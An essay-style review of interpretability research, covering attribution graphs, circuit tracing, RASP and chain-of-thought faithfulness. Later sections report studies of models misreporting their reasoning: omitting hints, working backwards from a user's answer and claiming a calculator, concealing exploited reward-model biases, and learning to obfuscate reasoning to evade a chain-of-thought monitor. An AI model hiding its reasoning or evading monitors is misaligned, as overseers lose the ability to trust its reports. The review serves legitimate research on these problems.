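Fleisher (2022), in *Understanding, Idealization, and Explainable AI*, defends simplified explanations of AI systems by comparing them with idealised models in science. The ideal gas law falsely treats molecules as points that don't attract one another, but it helps people understand how pressure, volume and temperature are related. In his view, a simplified model of an AI system can provide real understanding in the same way, even if it works differently from the system. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability*,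 draw on this argument when they define a faithful explanation as a correct causal abstraction. By their definition, an explanation doesn't have to mention every internal computation.

But the defence applies only to some false simplifications. Describing a tree of pairwise parities as a running total would also simplify a network, but it would lead to wrong predictions about what happens when an intermediate value changes. An idealisation accurate enough to predict the output may therefore be too inaccurate to describe the order of the steps.

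### Whether one stored belief can be the cause

Ramsey, Stich and Garon (1990), in *Connectionism, Eliminativism and the Future of Folk Psychology*, raised a deeper doubt about whether a distributed network contains the separate causes that people cite in ordinary explanations. People usually assume that someone can hold many beliefs and act on only one of them. For example, Alice may have two reasons to go to her office, to send e-mail and to talk to her research assistant, but go for only one of them.

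Ramsey, Stich and Garon trained a network with 16 input units, 4 hidden units and 1 output unit to judge whether 16 simple sentences, such as "Dogs have fur", were true. The same weights stored everything the network had learned. A second network, trained on the same sentences plus one more, had different weights throughout, and no part of it corresponded to the extra sentence. They argued that all the stored information takes part in every judgement, so it makes no sense to ask which item caused a given answer. They concluded that if human memory works this way, beliefs as people ordinarily understand them do not exist.

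Clark (1990) replied in *Connectionist Minds* that individual units and weights are the wrong level for finding beliefs, because distinct states can appear when researchers analyse patterns of activation. Ramsey, Stich and Garon had anticipated this kind of answer, objecting that beliefs last whereas activation patterns come and go. Forster and Saidel (1994), in *Connectionism and the Fate of Folk Psychology*, challenged the inference that representations stored together must also act together. In their counterexample, the same units and connections encode several representations, but not all of them are causally active at once.

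Interventions on language models support part of these replies. Queloz and Beckmann discuss an experiment in which Claude 3.5 Haiku chose the next question for a pregnant patient with high blood pressure and abdominal pain. The model suggested asking about visual disturbances, a symptom of preeclampsia. When researchers suppressed the features for preeclampsia, its first choice changed to decreased appetite, which fits a rival diagnosis. One identifiable concept therefore had its own effect on the model's answer, even though the model stores its knowledge in shared weights.

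The experiment concerns what was active during one run. It doesn't isolate the stored fact that preeclampsia can disturb vision, so it leaves open whether that fact exists as a separate item in the weights. "The preeclampsia feature" is also shorthand for several features with slightly different contents. Still, finding a separate cause among the activations may be enough to explain a single answer.

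### Two faulty inferences about understanding

Queloz and Beckmann ask when we can say that a model understands what it is doing. They think a doctor deciding whether to trust a model's diagnosis can't avoid this question, because a model can score well on a benchmark by using shortcuts that fail on an unusual case. People usually expect one source of understanding behind all of a person's abilities in a subject. Queloz and Beckmann argue that this expectation leads to two mistakes when applied to language models.

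The first is the localisation fallacy, which is to conclude that a network has no reliable mechanism for a task because one circuit is idle. Anyone who reasons this way assumes that a task has only one reliable circuit.

The second is the heuristic exclusion fallacy, which is concluding that a model doesn't understand because it has been found to use a crude rule. Claude's rough estimate for 36 + 59 is a crude rule, but it forms a sound method when combined with the last-digit pathway.

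Sometimes, though, a crude rule is the correct explanation. Queloz and Beckmann describe a GPT-2 model that learned to classify film reviews as positive or negative, and did so reliably on its usual data. The model relied on actors' names that happened to correlate with good or bad reviews, and replacing a name often reversed its classification. Researchers who find a heuristic therefore need to test whether other pathways correct it before they accept or reject it as the explanation.

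By their definition, a model understands what it is doing in a given case if its output comes from "sound circuitry", meaning components that preserve the relationships in the subject that matter for the task. This circuitry must be present, become active, apply correctly to the case and control the output. It may consist of several pathways and may differ from case to case.

A transformer trained on taxi routes in Manhattan sometimes made impossible moves, and the researchers who first tested it concluded that it had not learned the street map. Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas later recovered an accurate map from its activations and traced the errors to a weak signal for the taxi's position, which failed on detours and long trips. If they are right, the model had learned the map but could not always locate the taxi on it. However, Sutter and colleagues' results show that a flexible enough method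 can recover structure that a network doesn't use, so recovering the map doesn't prove that the model uses it.

Queloz and Beckmann's definition allows for many circuits, because any sound circuit satisfies it. The definition is harder to reconcile with Méloux and colleagues' finding that one circuit can have hundreds of interpretations consistent with its activations. To call a circuit sound, we need to know what its states represent, and Queloz and Beckmann require independent support for that interpretation. Consistency with the activations did not provide that support, even in a network with six hidden neurons.

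## From a recorded computation to a written explanation

Méloux and colleagues could list every interpretation of a network with six hidden neurons. Nobody can do that for a commercial language model, so researchers build a single account through a series of choices, each of which leaves something out. In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) describe the procedure that produced the graph for 36 + 59. They applied it to an 18-layer research model and to Claude 3.5 Haiku, and measured how much was lost at many of the steps.

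| Step | What is lost | Published figure |
|---|---|---|
| Train a cross-layer transcoder | Activity that its features can't reconstruct | Error of 11.5% for the 18-layer model and 21.7% for Haiku |
| Put it in place of the MLPs | Agreement with the original model | Same top next token for 50% of prompts (18-layer model) |
| Hold the attention weights fixed | The reasons why heads attended where they did | None |
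| Compute contributions between features | Influence that begins in unexplained error terms | 39% in one representative graph |
| Prune | Many weak contributions | About 10 times fewer nodes and 500 times fewer links, with 20% less completeness |
| Name the features | Differences between a feature and its label | None |
| Group them | Differences within a group | None |
| Test by intervention | Effects too fine for the test to detect | Correlation of 0.72 between predicted and actual effects |
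| Write the story | Everything outside the chosen part of the graph | Satisfying insight for about a quarter of prompts |

### Building a copy that researchers can trace

MLPs are the first obstacle. Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda point out in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits* that a typical feature combines a very large number of neurons, each with its own nonlinearity. Transcoders avoid this problem by replacing the neurons with features. The largest transcoders in *Circuit Tracing* had 10 million features for the 18-layer model, with about 88 active at each token, and 30 million for Haiku, with about 235 active.

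Haiku's transcoder was less accurate despite having three times as many features. The 50% agreement in the table comes from a fairly hard test, which used only tokens that the original model predicted correctly with less than 80% confidence. Still, small errors in early layers grow in later ones, so the copy is too inaccurate to study directly.

Ameisen and colleagues correct the copy separately for each prompt. They add back the difference between each MLP's real output and its reconstruction as a fixed "error node", and they hold the attention weights and the rescaling in layer normalisation at their recorded values. The corrected copy then produces exactly the same output as the original model for that prompt. The correction guarantees this match, so the match is not evidence that the copy reaches the answer in the same way as the original.

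Fixing these values also makes the links between features simple to calculate:

**contribution of one feature to another = its activation × the weight of the link**

A feature's total input is the sum of these contributions. Suppose that a "Texas" feature receives 3 from a "Dallas" feature, 0.5 from a "state" feature and 0.5 from an error node. "Dallas" then supplies three quarters of the input. The eighth that comes from the error node is unexplained, because nothing in the graph leads to that node. In one real case, Claude refused a request for malware that was disguised with scrambled spelling. Nearly all the nodes at the scrambled words were error nodes, so the researchers couldn't trace the source of the refusal.

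### Pruning, naming and grouping

Even a short prompt can produce a graph with millions of links. The pruning step ranks nodes by their influence on the output through all routes and, by default, keeps the top ones that together account for 80% of it. It then prunes the links in a similar way. Ameisen and colleagues call these thresholds arbitrary. They show the effect of changing them on a prompt that asks for an acronym:

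| Influence kept | Nodes | Completeness |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 236 | 0.87 |
| 90% | 137 | 0.83 |
| 80% (default) | 55 | 0.70 |
| 70% | 27 | 0.58 |

Completeness is roughly the share of the input to influential nodes that comes from other visible nodes, with pruned nodes counted as errors. In this example, reducing the graph from 236 nodes to 55 lowers completeness by 17 percentage points. Many pruned graphs are larger, with hundreds of nodes and tens of thousands of links.

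The graphs also show only active features, although an inactive one may be essential to explaining an answer. Claude has "can't answer" features that are active by default and that familiar names suppress. To explain why Claude invented an answer about someone whose name it recognised, a researcher has to find out why those features were inactive.

The number of steps in a graph depends partly on the type of transcoder used to build it. For the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", separate transcoders for each layer gave a chain of seven "Copenhagen" features, each activating the next. The cross-layer transcoder reduced the chain to features in the first layer. The shorter graph is easier to read, but it doesn't show that "Copenhagen" and "Denmark" features reinforce each other, as they do in the longer one.

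Researchers name a feature mostly by looking at texts that activate it. Addition was a rare case where they could check the names, using plots for all 10,000 sums, and they found numerous mistakes. For example, they had labelled one feature "the sum ends in 5" when it detected a 6 and a 9 in the inputs. Similar mistakes would be harder to find in a feature for harmful requests, because there is no complete list of inputs to check it against.

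A feature's name can also be too general. Ameisen and colleagues wrote twelve prompts that Claude completes with "during" and looked for a feature that was active on all of them, as a true "say 'during'" feature would be, but every candidate was active on only some of them.

Grouping deals with this by treating several features as one unit, called a supernode. In a prompt about the "National Digital Analytics Group", three features respond to the word "digital" in different cases and contexts. Only the initial D matters for the acronym, so the researchers grouped them. They chose such groups by hand and did not measure the groups' coherence. Nor did they measure how much of the model's behaviour the final diagrams explain, since the diagrams deliberately omit necessary but obvious features, such as those that register that a prompt is about mathematics. The step that does the most to make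 the result look like a story, reducing hundreds of nodes to a handful of labelled boxes, therefore has no quantitative evaluation.

### What the interventions test

The graph describes the corrected copy, so researchers test it by changing features in the real model. If the graph links feature A to B and B to C, suppressing A will almost certainly weaken B as long as the attention weights stay fixed. Researchers therefore learn more from checking whether C and the model's answer also change as predicted.

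The evidence is weaker for long chains than for short ones. When Ameisen and colleagues disturbed the copy and the original in the same way, the resulting changes were similar one layer later, with a cosine similarity of about 0.8 (1 would mean the same direction), but they diverged significantly over more layers. Researchers also usually change whole groups at once, often with exaggerated strength, and choose the range of layers where the effect is largest. Such a test can confirm that a group matters in roughly the expected way, but it gives little evidence about the individual links.

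### The capital of the state containing Dallas

Claude 3.5 Haiku completes "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". The tidy explanation has two steps: Dallas is in Texas, and the capital of Texas is Austin. Lindsey and colleagues found both steps in the graph, along with several other routes:

- Features for "Dallas", with some help from "state", activate features for "Texas".
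- Separately, features for "capital" activate a group that favours the names of capitals, which the researchers call "say a capital".
- "Texas" and "say a capital" both raise the score of "Austin", partly directly and partly through a "say Austin" group.
- "Dallas" also activates "say Austin" directly, without going through "Texas".

The last route is a shortcut, perhaps a learned association between the two cities. Lindsey and colleagues conclude that Claude does reason in two steps here, but uses the shortcut at the same time. The simple explanation also omits the second route, without which nothing would lead the model to name a capital rather than some other fact about Texas. When the researchers suppressed "say a capital", Claude no longer answered with capitals.

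Each box in the diagram also contains features with different meanings. One feature in the "Texas" group responds to the state's law and government. One in the "say Austin" group responds to landmarks in central Texas, and is included because it strongly promotes the word "Austin". The "capital" group includes features for the English word and others that respond to the same idea in several languages. Lindsey and colleagues also found a late feature that makes "Austin" less likely when it is already the probable next word, much like the negative name movers in GPT-2. They suspect that such features regulate the model's confidence.

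To test the Texas step, the researchers suppressed the "Texas" features and activated features from a similar prompt about another place. Without any change, Claude gave "Austin" a probability of 98%. The results of the swaps were:

| Features that replaced "Texas" | Strength | New top answer | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| California | 2× | Sacramento | 97% |
| Georgia | 2× | Atlanta | 78% |
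| British Columbia | 8× | Victoria | 92% |
| China | 8× | Beijing | 66% |
| Byzantine Empire | 8× | Constantinople | 93% |

This is strong evidence that the state is a real intermediate result. The prompt still mentioned Dallas, so the shortcut was available, but it was too weak to keep "Austin" as the answer. The swaps don't show how much the shortcut normally contributes, because the researchers set the "Texas" features to minus twice their usual value, which opposes "Austin" more strongly than removing them would. Swapping in places other than US states took a much stronger intervention. Lindsey and colleagues suggest that these places fit less naturally into the circuit, in which case "the place that contains the city" would be too general a name for the step.

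A trained researcher can often spot the main mechanisms in a graph within ten minutes and understand the overall picture in one or two hours. But nearly every prompt that Lindsey and colleagues examined had several routes to the answer, and they say their written accounts almost always leave out part of the mechanism.

### Why a head attends where it does

The Dallas graph shows that information about the city reached the end of the prompt, but not why an attention head moved it there. Sometimes that is the main thing to explain, as when Claude completes "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt" with "Sally". The graph for this prompt links the earlier "Sally" directly to the answer and, like path expansion, omits why the induction head attended to it. Ameisen and colleagues call this omission a kind of regression, since earlier methods could explain the head's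 attention.

A harder example is a multiple-choice question asking when the Second World War ended, for which Claude chooses option B, 1945. The graph attributes this answer to a feature that is active after "(b)", but doesn't show how Claude recognised the right year. The researchers found by hand three features that seem to mark the correct option, and interventions confirmed that these play a crucial role. They could only guess at the rest of the mechanism.

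If a query and a key are both sums of features, the attention score is a sum over pairs, with one feature from each side. With a hundred active features at each of two positions, one head has 10,000 pairs to examine. *Interactions between crosscoder features* makes this more manageable by separating the average query and key from what is specific to a token:

***q* · *k* = *q̄* · *k̄* + *q̄* · *k*′ + *q*′ · *k̄* + *q*′ · *k*′**

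Here *q̄* and *k̄* are the averages, and *q*′ and *k*′ are the differences from them. The second term picks out tokens that the head attends to regardless of the current token. The last term picks out particular combinations, such as a query for "the current word is Aunt" and a key for "the previous word was Aunt". In one example text, these interactions were quite sparse, with one pair of features much stronger than any other. One example can't establish that this is typical, but if it is, a short explanation of where a head attends may be possible.

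Other methods look for structure in the query and key matrices themselves. *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances* (2026) describes work that splits these matrices into channels, some for a token's position and others for its content.

Draye and colleagues returned to the five heads that link "large" to "small" in their sparse GPT-2 and traced which features shaped the heads' queries and keys. The keys depended mainly on features for "opposite" and "large", and the queries on features at the final position. This partly explains why the heads attended to "large", and Draye and colleagues say it agrees with a 2025 study of attention by Kamath and colleagues.

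Even with these methods, the explanation for one head may be incomplete. If several heads perform one function together through attention superposition, the reason for attending to a token may be spread across all of them. A full account would also need extra branches for every important attention link, which would make the graphs harder to read.

### Writing the description automatically

According to Neuronpedia, a platform for exploring model features, researchers from five organisations have replicated and extended work on attribution graphs. Reading the graphs is still slow, and several groups have tried to automate it. *Automated Attribution Graph Interpretation via Probe Prompting* (2025) automates this with fixed rules. It records how each feature responds to a set of related prompts, assigns the feature to one of four roles, and merges features with the same role and name. To check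 the result, it compares the effect of swapping a group's features with the effect of swapping matched random features.

Patel, Zhang and Hu (2026), in *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs*, instead use a language model to describe each feature from example texts and then sort the descriptions into groups. Processing a graph costs between a few cents and about 60 cents. Patel and colleagues tested whether a language model could match a group's description to its members on 15 graphs that people had already annotated. For groups of similar size, the model picked the right feature out of ten in 81% of cases for the automatic groups and 67% for the human ones. It scored about 82% on both when it had to pick out texts that activated the group. A language model wrote the descriptions for both sets of groups, so the test compares how people and the automatic method group features, not how well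 they describe them.

Patel and colleagues also ran the method on 100 questions like the Dallas one in Gemma-2-2B. It found a group for the intermediate state or country in 97 of them. Suppressing these groups made the correct answer less likely, so the groups contributed to the answer. But the score counts only whether the intermediate step appears, so it doesn't reflect whether the method found or missed a shortcut. The method also ignores where features are and how they are connected, and its labels were too coarse to capture the known structure of arithmetic.

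*ADAG* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes neurons by what they do in the prompts under study. For each neuron in Llama 3.1 8B, it calculates how much each input word contributed to the neuron's activity and how much the neuron contributed to each candidate answer. It then groups neurons with similar contribution profiles. One language model writes a description of each group, and another tries to predict the profile from the description alone. The description's score is the correlation between the predicted and real profiles.

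On the capitals task, human and automatic descriptions predicted the inputs about equally well, with average scores of 0.78 and 0.77. The automatic descriptions were better at predicting effects on the output, scoring 0.81 to the human descriptions' 0.65. They may have had an advantage, because the system keeps the best-scoring of several attempts. For the "say Austin" group, the human description of the inputs scored 0.67 and the automatic one 0.44.

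Arora and colleagues also found that, after the first three layers, the eight preceding words were not enough to explain what activated a neuron. The usual practice of naming features from short text examples can therefore mislead both people and language models. Their method still treats attention weights as fixed, so it doesn't explain them. The scores also apply to one group at a time, so an explanation with eight accurate labels could still be inaccurate if the arrows between them are wrong.

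Patel and colleagues tried their system on 1,000 prompts from Wikipedia. A language model selected ten graphs for people to review, and the researchers found two interesting. One was for the prompt "Internationally, La Maison en Petits Cubes won the Academy Award for Best", which the model continued with "Animated". The graph had separate groups for several award categories, including animation and documentary, all active together. It would be accurate to say that the model promoted several continuations in parallel, rather than in a sequence of steps, and that "Animated" had the most support.

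### Prose, graphs and programs

As with 36 + 59, prose can describe the Dallas computation without adding a false order: "Dallas activated features for Texas, and the word 'capital' independently activated features that favour capitals. Both sets of features raised the score of Austin, as did a weaker direct link from Dallas." The word "weaker" goes slightly beyond the evidence, because the swaps did not measure the direct link in a normal run. A graph can give the strength of every link without using words like "weaker", but its nodes still need names, and it covers only one prompt.

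A mathematical description without words would not help someone who has to decide whether to trust an answer. Queloz and Beckmann argue that even with a complete mathematical description of a forward pass, a doctor could not tell from that alone whether the model had followed the structure of a disease or only matched superficial patterns. Someone has to interpret the calculation. A program can also serve as an interpretation, because its variables can have readable names and anyone can run it on new inputs.

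RASP is a small programming language whose operations resemble those of a transformer. Its basic values are whole sequences, such as the tokens of a text or their positions. "Select" chooses, for every position at once, which positions to read from, much as attention does. "Aggregate" then combines the values found there. The induction circuit takes two lines:

**previous = aggregate(select(position = own position − 1), tokens)**

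**next = aggregate(select(previous = own token), tokens)**

For the "Mr Potter" example, with later positions masked and one token per word, the program computes these sequences:

| Position | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token | Mr | Potter | sat | down | Then | Mr |
| previous | – | Mr | Potter | sat | down | Then |
| next | – | – | – | – | – | Potter |

The second line must come after the first because it uses "previous". Each line computes the values for all positions at the same time, not from left to right. The two pathways for 36 + 59 could likewise be separate lines that don't use each other's variables, so a reader could see from the program that swapping them would change nothing.

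Researchers can also compile a RASP program into the weights of a transformer. Because they know the algorithm the network uses, they can check whether an interpretability method finds it. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) describes two collections for this purpose, with 121 and 86 programs. But compiled networks are tidier than trained ones, because their variables must occupy separate directions, without superposition, and their attention either selects a position or ignores it. One of the collections includes networks adjusted to have weights more like those of trained models. Another approach restricts training so that the finished weights always correspond to a valid RASP program.

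*Discovering Interpretable Algorithms by Decompiling Transformers to RASP* (Huang, Bakalova and colleagues, 2026) presents a method for turning the weights of an ordinary trained transformer into a program. The method rewrites the whole transformer as a RASP program, then uses interventions to find a small part of that program that is enough to do the task. In tests on small transformers trained on algorithmic tasks and formal languages, it often recovered simple, readable programs when the model also worked on inputs longer than those in its training. Huang and colleagues call this the most direct evidence so far that transformers implement such programs.

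Several different programs might each be enough to do the task, as Chen and colleagues' circuits were for the John and Mary task. A model that handles longer inputs has probably learned a general rule, which makes a short program more likely to exist. Claude's answer about Dallas depends on a learned fact and a shortcut as well as a rule, so a program for it would have to include all three.

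## What models say about their own reasoning

A model can also describe its own reasoning, and this description is much easier to obtain than a graph or program written by researchers. After Claude 3.5 Haiku answered 36 + 59 with just "95", Lindsey and colleagues asked it how it got that. Claude replied that it had added the ones to get 15, carried the 1, and added the tens (3 + 5 + 1) to get 9. The attribution graph for this conversation contained the same features as the graph for the sum alone, where one pathway estimated the rough size of the answer and another computed its last digit.

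The reply is right that Claude combined the 6 and the 9, and like many people, Claude has memorised the addition table for single digits. But nothing in the graph corresponds to the carried 1. Lindsey and colleagues attribute the mismatch to training, which did nothing to make Claude's explanation match its method. Claude learned to explain sums by imitating explanations in its training text, and learned to add through adjustments to its weights that made its answers more accurate.

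Claude also gave this explanation after the answer, so the explanation can't have caused the answer. If Claude had written the same words first, later forward passes could have read each digit, and the carried 1 could have been a real step in the calculation. We can't judge a chain of thought by the accuracy of explanations given afterwards, because a chain of thought comes before the answer.

Many researchers treat chains of thought as explanations. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (Barez et al.) used a language model to classify 1,000 papers that mention chain of thought. In 217 of them, the method or a safety argument depended on the written reasoning accurately describing the model's computation. Among medical papers, this was true of 14 out of 35.

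### One text and many routes

Barez and colleagues argue that the transformer architecture makes a model's account of its own reasoning unreliable. Because a transformer can reach an answer by several causal routes at once, they conclude that a sequential account can capture at most one of them and usually leaves out factors that influenced the answer.

They judge a chain of thought by four criteria:

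- **Causal relevance:** each step matters to the conclusion. If replacing a statement with its opposite leaves the answer unchanged, the statement is irrelevant.
- **Causal dependence:** the conclusion results from the stated reasoning. Suppose a model has to find the perimeter of a right triangle with sides of 5, 12 and 13 cm, and the prompt includes the false line "5 cm + 12 cm + 13 cm = 32 cm". A model that copies 32 without mentioning this line fails the criterion.
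- **Completeness:** the text mentions every cause that was critical to the answer, though not every internal operation.
- **Soundness:** the steps follow the standards of correct reasoning, such as logical or legal rules.

Barez and colleagues call these criteria jointly necessary, but they also say that soundness is not a strict requirement, because a model can reason incorrectly. The second view is more plausible, because if a model makes a bad inference and writes it down, the account is faithful and the reader can find the mistake.

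Barez and colleagues support their case with both measurements and illustrations. They write that a model solving 24 ÷ 3 recognises a memorised fact, places 24 in the multiplication table for 8 and computes the division, all in parallel. They report no experiment on this problem, and the two papers they cite for it are mainly about addition. Their account of three simultaneous routes to √144 is also an illustration. The measurements are of the parallel answer-writing in Llama-2 and the compensation between layers described earlier. They acknowledge that results from a model as small as Llama-2 7B may not hold for larger ones, though they expect the mismatch to persist.

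The conclusion also goes further than the premises allow. A writer can describe parallel routes without implying a false order, as the descriptions of 36 + 59 and the Dallas prompt showed. Parallel computation makes a full account longer, so the writer has to choose what to include, but can still include more than one route.

Parallelism also doesn't explain why Claude said it carried the 1. If a model described only one of its several routes, its account would be incomplete, but every step in it would be real. Carrying the 1 isn't a step in either of the routes that the researchers found.

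### Working backwards from a suggested answer

A chain of thought can also present steps in the reverse of the order in which the model derived them. Lindsey and colleagues asked Claude to find cos(23423) and multiply it by 5. Claude can't compute this cosine directly. When the prompt said that the user had worked the problem out by hand and got 4, Claude derived a cosine of about 0.8 from that answer, but wrote the 0.8 first and then multiplied it by 5 to get 4.

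In the attribution graph, features for the suggested answer, 4, and for the coming multiplication by 5 led to a feature for 4/5 = 0.8. Claude had therefore worked backward from the suggested answer to get the intermediate value. Suppressing these features made Claude less likely to write 0.8. When the researchers changed the user's answer, Claude's reasoning consistently arrived at the new one.

A comparison problem required the square root of 0.64. The graph showed Claude computing the square root of 64, and Claude gave the right result whatever answer the user suggested, although it sometimes second-guessed itself. In a third case, without a suggested answer, Claude claimed to have found the cosine with a calculator, which it did not have. The graph showed no sign of a real calculation, but the method could have missed one.

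Once Claude had written 0.8, later forward passes could read it, so the final 4 probably depended on the written step. Someone who changed the 0.8 and saw the answer change would correctly conclude that the step affected the answer, but would not learn where the 0.8 came from. The graph doesn't explain why Claude attended to the user's answer, because the method holds attention fixed. The researchers also had a clear guess about what they would find, which people who audit a model for unknown problems usually don't.

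### How often models mention a hint

Tracing one answer in this way is slow, so most of the evidence comes from a simpler test. Researchers ask a question with and without a hint, keep the cases where the hint changed the answer, and check whether the chain of thought mentions the hint.

In *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, Turpin and colleagues (2023) gave models prompts whose example multiple-choice questions always had the correct answer in the same position. GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 then often picked that position on new questions even when it was wrong, and accuracy fell by as much as 36%. The models' explanations never mentioned the position.

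Models trained to reason at length do better, but how much better depends on the study. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, Yanda Chen and colleagues (2025) gave such models explicit hints. According to Barez and colleagues, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint about 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 about 39%. The figure for R1 was 59% in Chua and Evans (2025), *Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?*, and 74.8% in *Lie to Me* (2026). The studies used different questions, hints and ways of judging the text, so the figures depend on the test as well as the model.

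*Lie to Me* also tested newer models and compared the text they write while reasoning with the answer they then give to the user:

| Model | Hint mentioned in the reasoning | Hint mentioned in the answer |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B | 93.0% | 0.0% |
| Step-3.5-Flash | 97.8% | 3.0% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale | 97.8% | 5.3% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 95.5% | 72.5% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 99.3% | 79.9% |

These figures only roughly indicate the gap, because they come from keyword matching, which counts any mention of the hint, even one that doesn't say it influenced the answer. For three of the five models, though, the gap is so large that someone who saw only the answer would almost never learn about the hint.

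### Deleting a written step

Other tests change the chain of thought and check whether the answer changes. In an example that Barez and colleagues credit to Lanham and colleagues (2023), a model explained that √144 = 12, and deleting the step "144 = 12 × 12" left the answer unchanged. Barez and colleagues take this as a sign that the step had little causal effect.

Removing or editing a written step to see whether the answer changes has the same weakness as ablating one attention head, because something else may compensate. If a model can find √144 from the question alone, it may still give 12 without the written step, even if it used that step in the original run. A changed answer doesn't prove that the step mattered either. Barez and colleagues note that an edited chain may be unlike anything the model would write, which could itself cause the failure.

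Even without any intervention, readers can see that some chains of thought are incomplete. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in the Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (Arcuschin et al., 2025) documents models that wrote a wrong intermediate result and still reached the right answer. For instance, a model might give a triangle's longest side as 16 and then use the correct value, 13, without mentioning the change. A reader can spot the inconsistency but can't tell from the chain how the model found 13.

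### Why a model might leave out a hint

Chua and Evans found that DeepSeek-R1 mentioned hints 59% of the time, compared with only 7% for DeepSeek-V3. DeepSeek made R1 by training V3's base model further, so the two have the same layers and heads, and parallel computation is probably not the main reason for these omissions. Chua and Evans suspect that R1's rule-based rewards encourage it to be open about its reasoning, though they lacked technical documentation for some of the models they studied.

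The gap between reasoning and answers also suggests that training affects what models report. GPT-OSS-120B mentioned the hint in 93% of its reasoning texts, so it could put the hint into words. It probably left the hint out of its answers because it had learned that answers should give arguments about the question, not remarks about the prompt.

Training can even teach a model to conceal what causes its output. Lindsey and colleagues examined a model that Marks and colleagues had deliberately trained to exploit the biases of a reward model, a system that scores responses during training. One bias was a preference for poems that end with a verse about the poem itself. A feature for these biases was active in all 100 short conversations that the researchers tried. Suppressing it and related features reduced the probability of such a verse from about 48% to 12%. The researchers could therefore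 identify the cause, but the model did not disclose it when asked, because its training had penalised any mention of the biases.

In *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation*, Baker and colleagues (2025) used a monitor of the chain of thought to set rewards. The models learned to write harmless-looking reasoning while still carrying out harmful strategies.

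### Incomplete accounts and false ones

Zaman and Srivastava (2025) argue in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* that hint tests confuse incompleteness with unfaithfulness, since an explanation can omit one cause and still be right about the causes it names. They repeated the usual test on three models with 3 to 8 billion parameters, using three hints: a sentence giving a Stanford professor's opinion, an answer in the prompt's metadata, and a pattern of black squares marking the answer. When a hint changed the answer, at least 80% of the chains of thought did not mention it.

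In other tests of the same chains, replacing the whole chain with an ellipsis changed the answer in more than 20% of cases in many settings, and in up to 60% for one model. Another test involved training the models to unlearn individual reasoning steps and checking whether this changed the answer they gave without writing a chain. In Llama 3.2 3B, at least half of the chains that could be tested this way contained a step whose unlearning changed the answer. Chains that omit the hint can therefore still contain causes of the answer.

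In another experiment, the researchers sampled many chains for each question to see whether any of them mentioned the hint. If *c* out of *n* samples mention it, the chance of finding at least one mention among *k* samples is

**1 − C(*n* − *c*, *k*) / C(*n*, *k*)**

where C(*n*, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* items from *n*. If 2 out of 10 chains mention the hint, the chance is 20% for a single chain but 67% for four. With the professor's opinion, this measure reached almost 90% at 16 samples for one model, although it stayed below 50% for the other two. With the other hints it barely rose.

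Zaman and Srivastava take the rise as a sign that the chains are incomplete. They argue that if mentions were random, all the hints would show similar growth. But chance could also produce uneven growth if models mention some hints more often than others. A 13% chance of a mention in each chain gives an 89% chance of at least one in 16 chains, while a 0.1% chance gives 1.6%. Either way, a user normally reads one chain, so a mention in another doesn't help them.

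Their best evidence comes from combining questions and chains from different runs. Let *x* be the question and *c* the chain that the model writes for it, and let *x*ₕ and *c*ₕ be the question with the hint and the chain written in response. If *p* is the probability of the answer that the hint suggests, then, averaged over many questions,

**direct effect = *p*(*x*ₕ, *c*) − *p*(*x*, *c*)**

**indirect effect = *p*(*x*, *c*ₕ) − *p*(*x*, *c*)**

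The next table shows the calculation with invented numbers.

| Question | Chain of thought | Probability of the suggested answer |
|---|---|---|
| Without hint | Written without hint | 10% |
| With hint | Written without hint | 30% |
| Without hint | Written with hint | 45% |

Here the hint raises the probability by 20 percentage points directly and by 35 points indirectly, through the chain, even if the chain never mentions the hint. When the hint was a professor's opinion, the actual indirect effects were clearly above zero for all three models and all three sets of questions. The chains therefore helped determine the models' answers.

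However, a misleading argument can still be a real cause of the answer. This happens when a hint leads a model to argue for option C and the model then chooses C because of that argument. A reader would still not know that the professor's opinion had determined which side the model argued for. Such a chain passes the test of causal dependence but fails that of completeness. Barez and colleagues accept that hint tests can overstate unfaithfulness, but they consider any notable amount of it dangerous.

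The judge that decided whether a chain mentioned the hint was also weak. It agreed with human labels 80% of the time, but it found only 31% of the real mentions, and only 36% of the mentions it reported were real. Agreement can still be high because most chains contain no mention. Zaman and Srivastava repeated the ellipsis and unlearning tests using only chains without any words from the hint, and reached the same conclusions.

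The hint experiments can't settle whether parallel computation causes models to omit the hint when they explain their reasoning. According to Zaman and Srivastava, a model may follow one route that uses the hint and fail to report that part, or it may follow several routes, only one of which uses the hint, and report another. Both would produce the same text, so researchers would need cases where they already know which routes are active to tell them apart, as Lindsey and colleagues did for a few prompts.

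### When the written steps do the work

In most hint tests, the prompt supplies an answer, so the model has little need to reason. On harder tasks, it may need the written steps to store intermediate results. Pan and colleagues describe a study of 20 benchmarks in which chains of thought helped mainly with maths and symbolic logic. The gains on other questions were much smaller, which suggests that models can often answer them without the written steps.

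Some evidence also suggests that models use what they have already written. Pan and colleagues describe "iteration heads", which attend to a model's earlier output to carry an interim result forward. Such a head might attend to "Step 4" when the model is about to write "Step 5". In another study, neurons in later layers tracked the state of a problem and updated it with each written step. This tracking still worked when the written steps were noisy or incomplete, so even a model that uses its text may keep a separate record that a reader can't see.

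Emmons and colleagues (2025) conclude in *When Chain of Thought Is Necessary, Language Models Struggle to Evade Monitors* that if a harmful plan is too complex for a model to work out without writing, some of the plan has to appear in the text. A monitor could then detect the plan even if the text is an incomplete account of the computation.

This argument assumes that a reader can understand the steps the model needs. But models can also benefit from filler tokens, as described earlier, and Barez and colleagues cite a study in which models trained on corrupted reasoning did about as well as those trained on correct reasoning. In such cases, the model needs the extra tokens but not their ordinary meaning, so Barez and colleagues suggest testing faithfulness separately for each kind of task.

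### Training a model to explain itself

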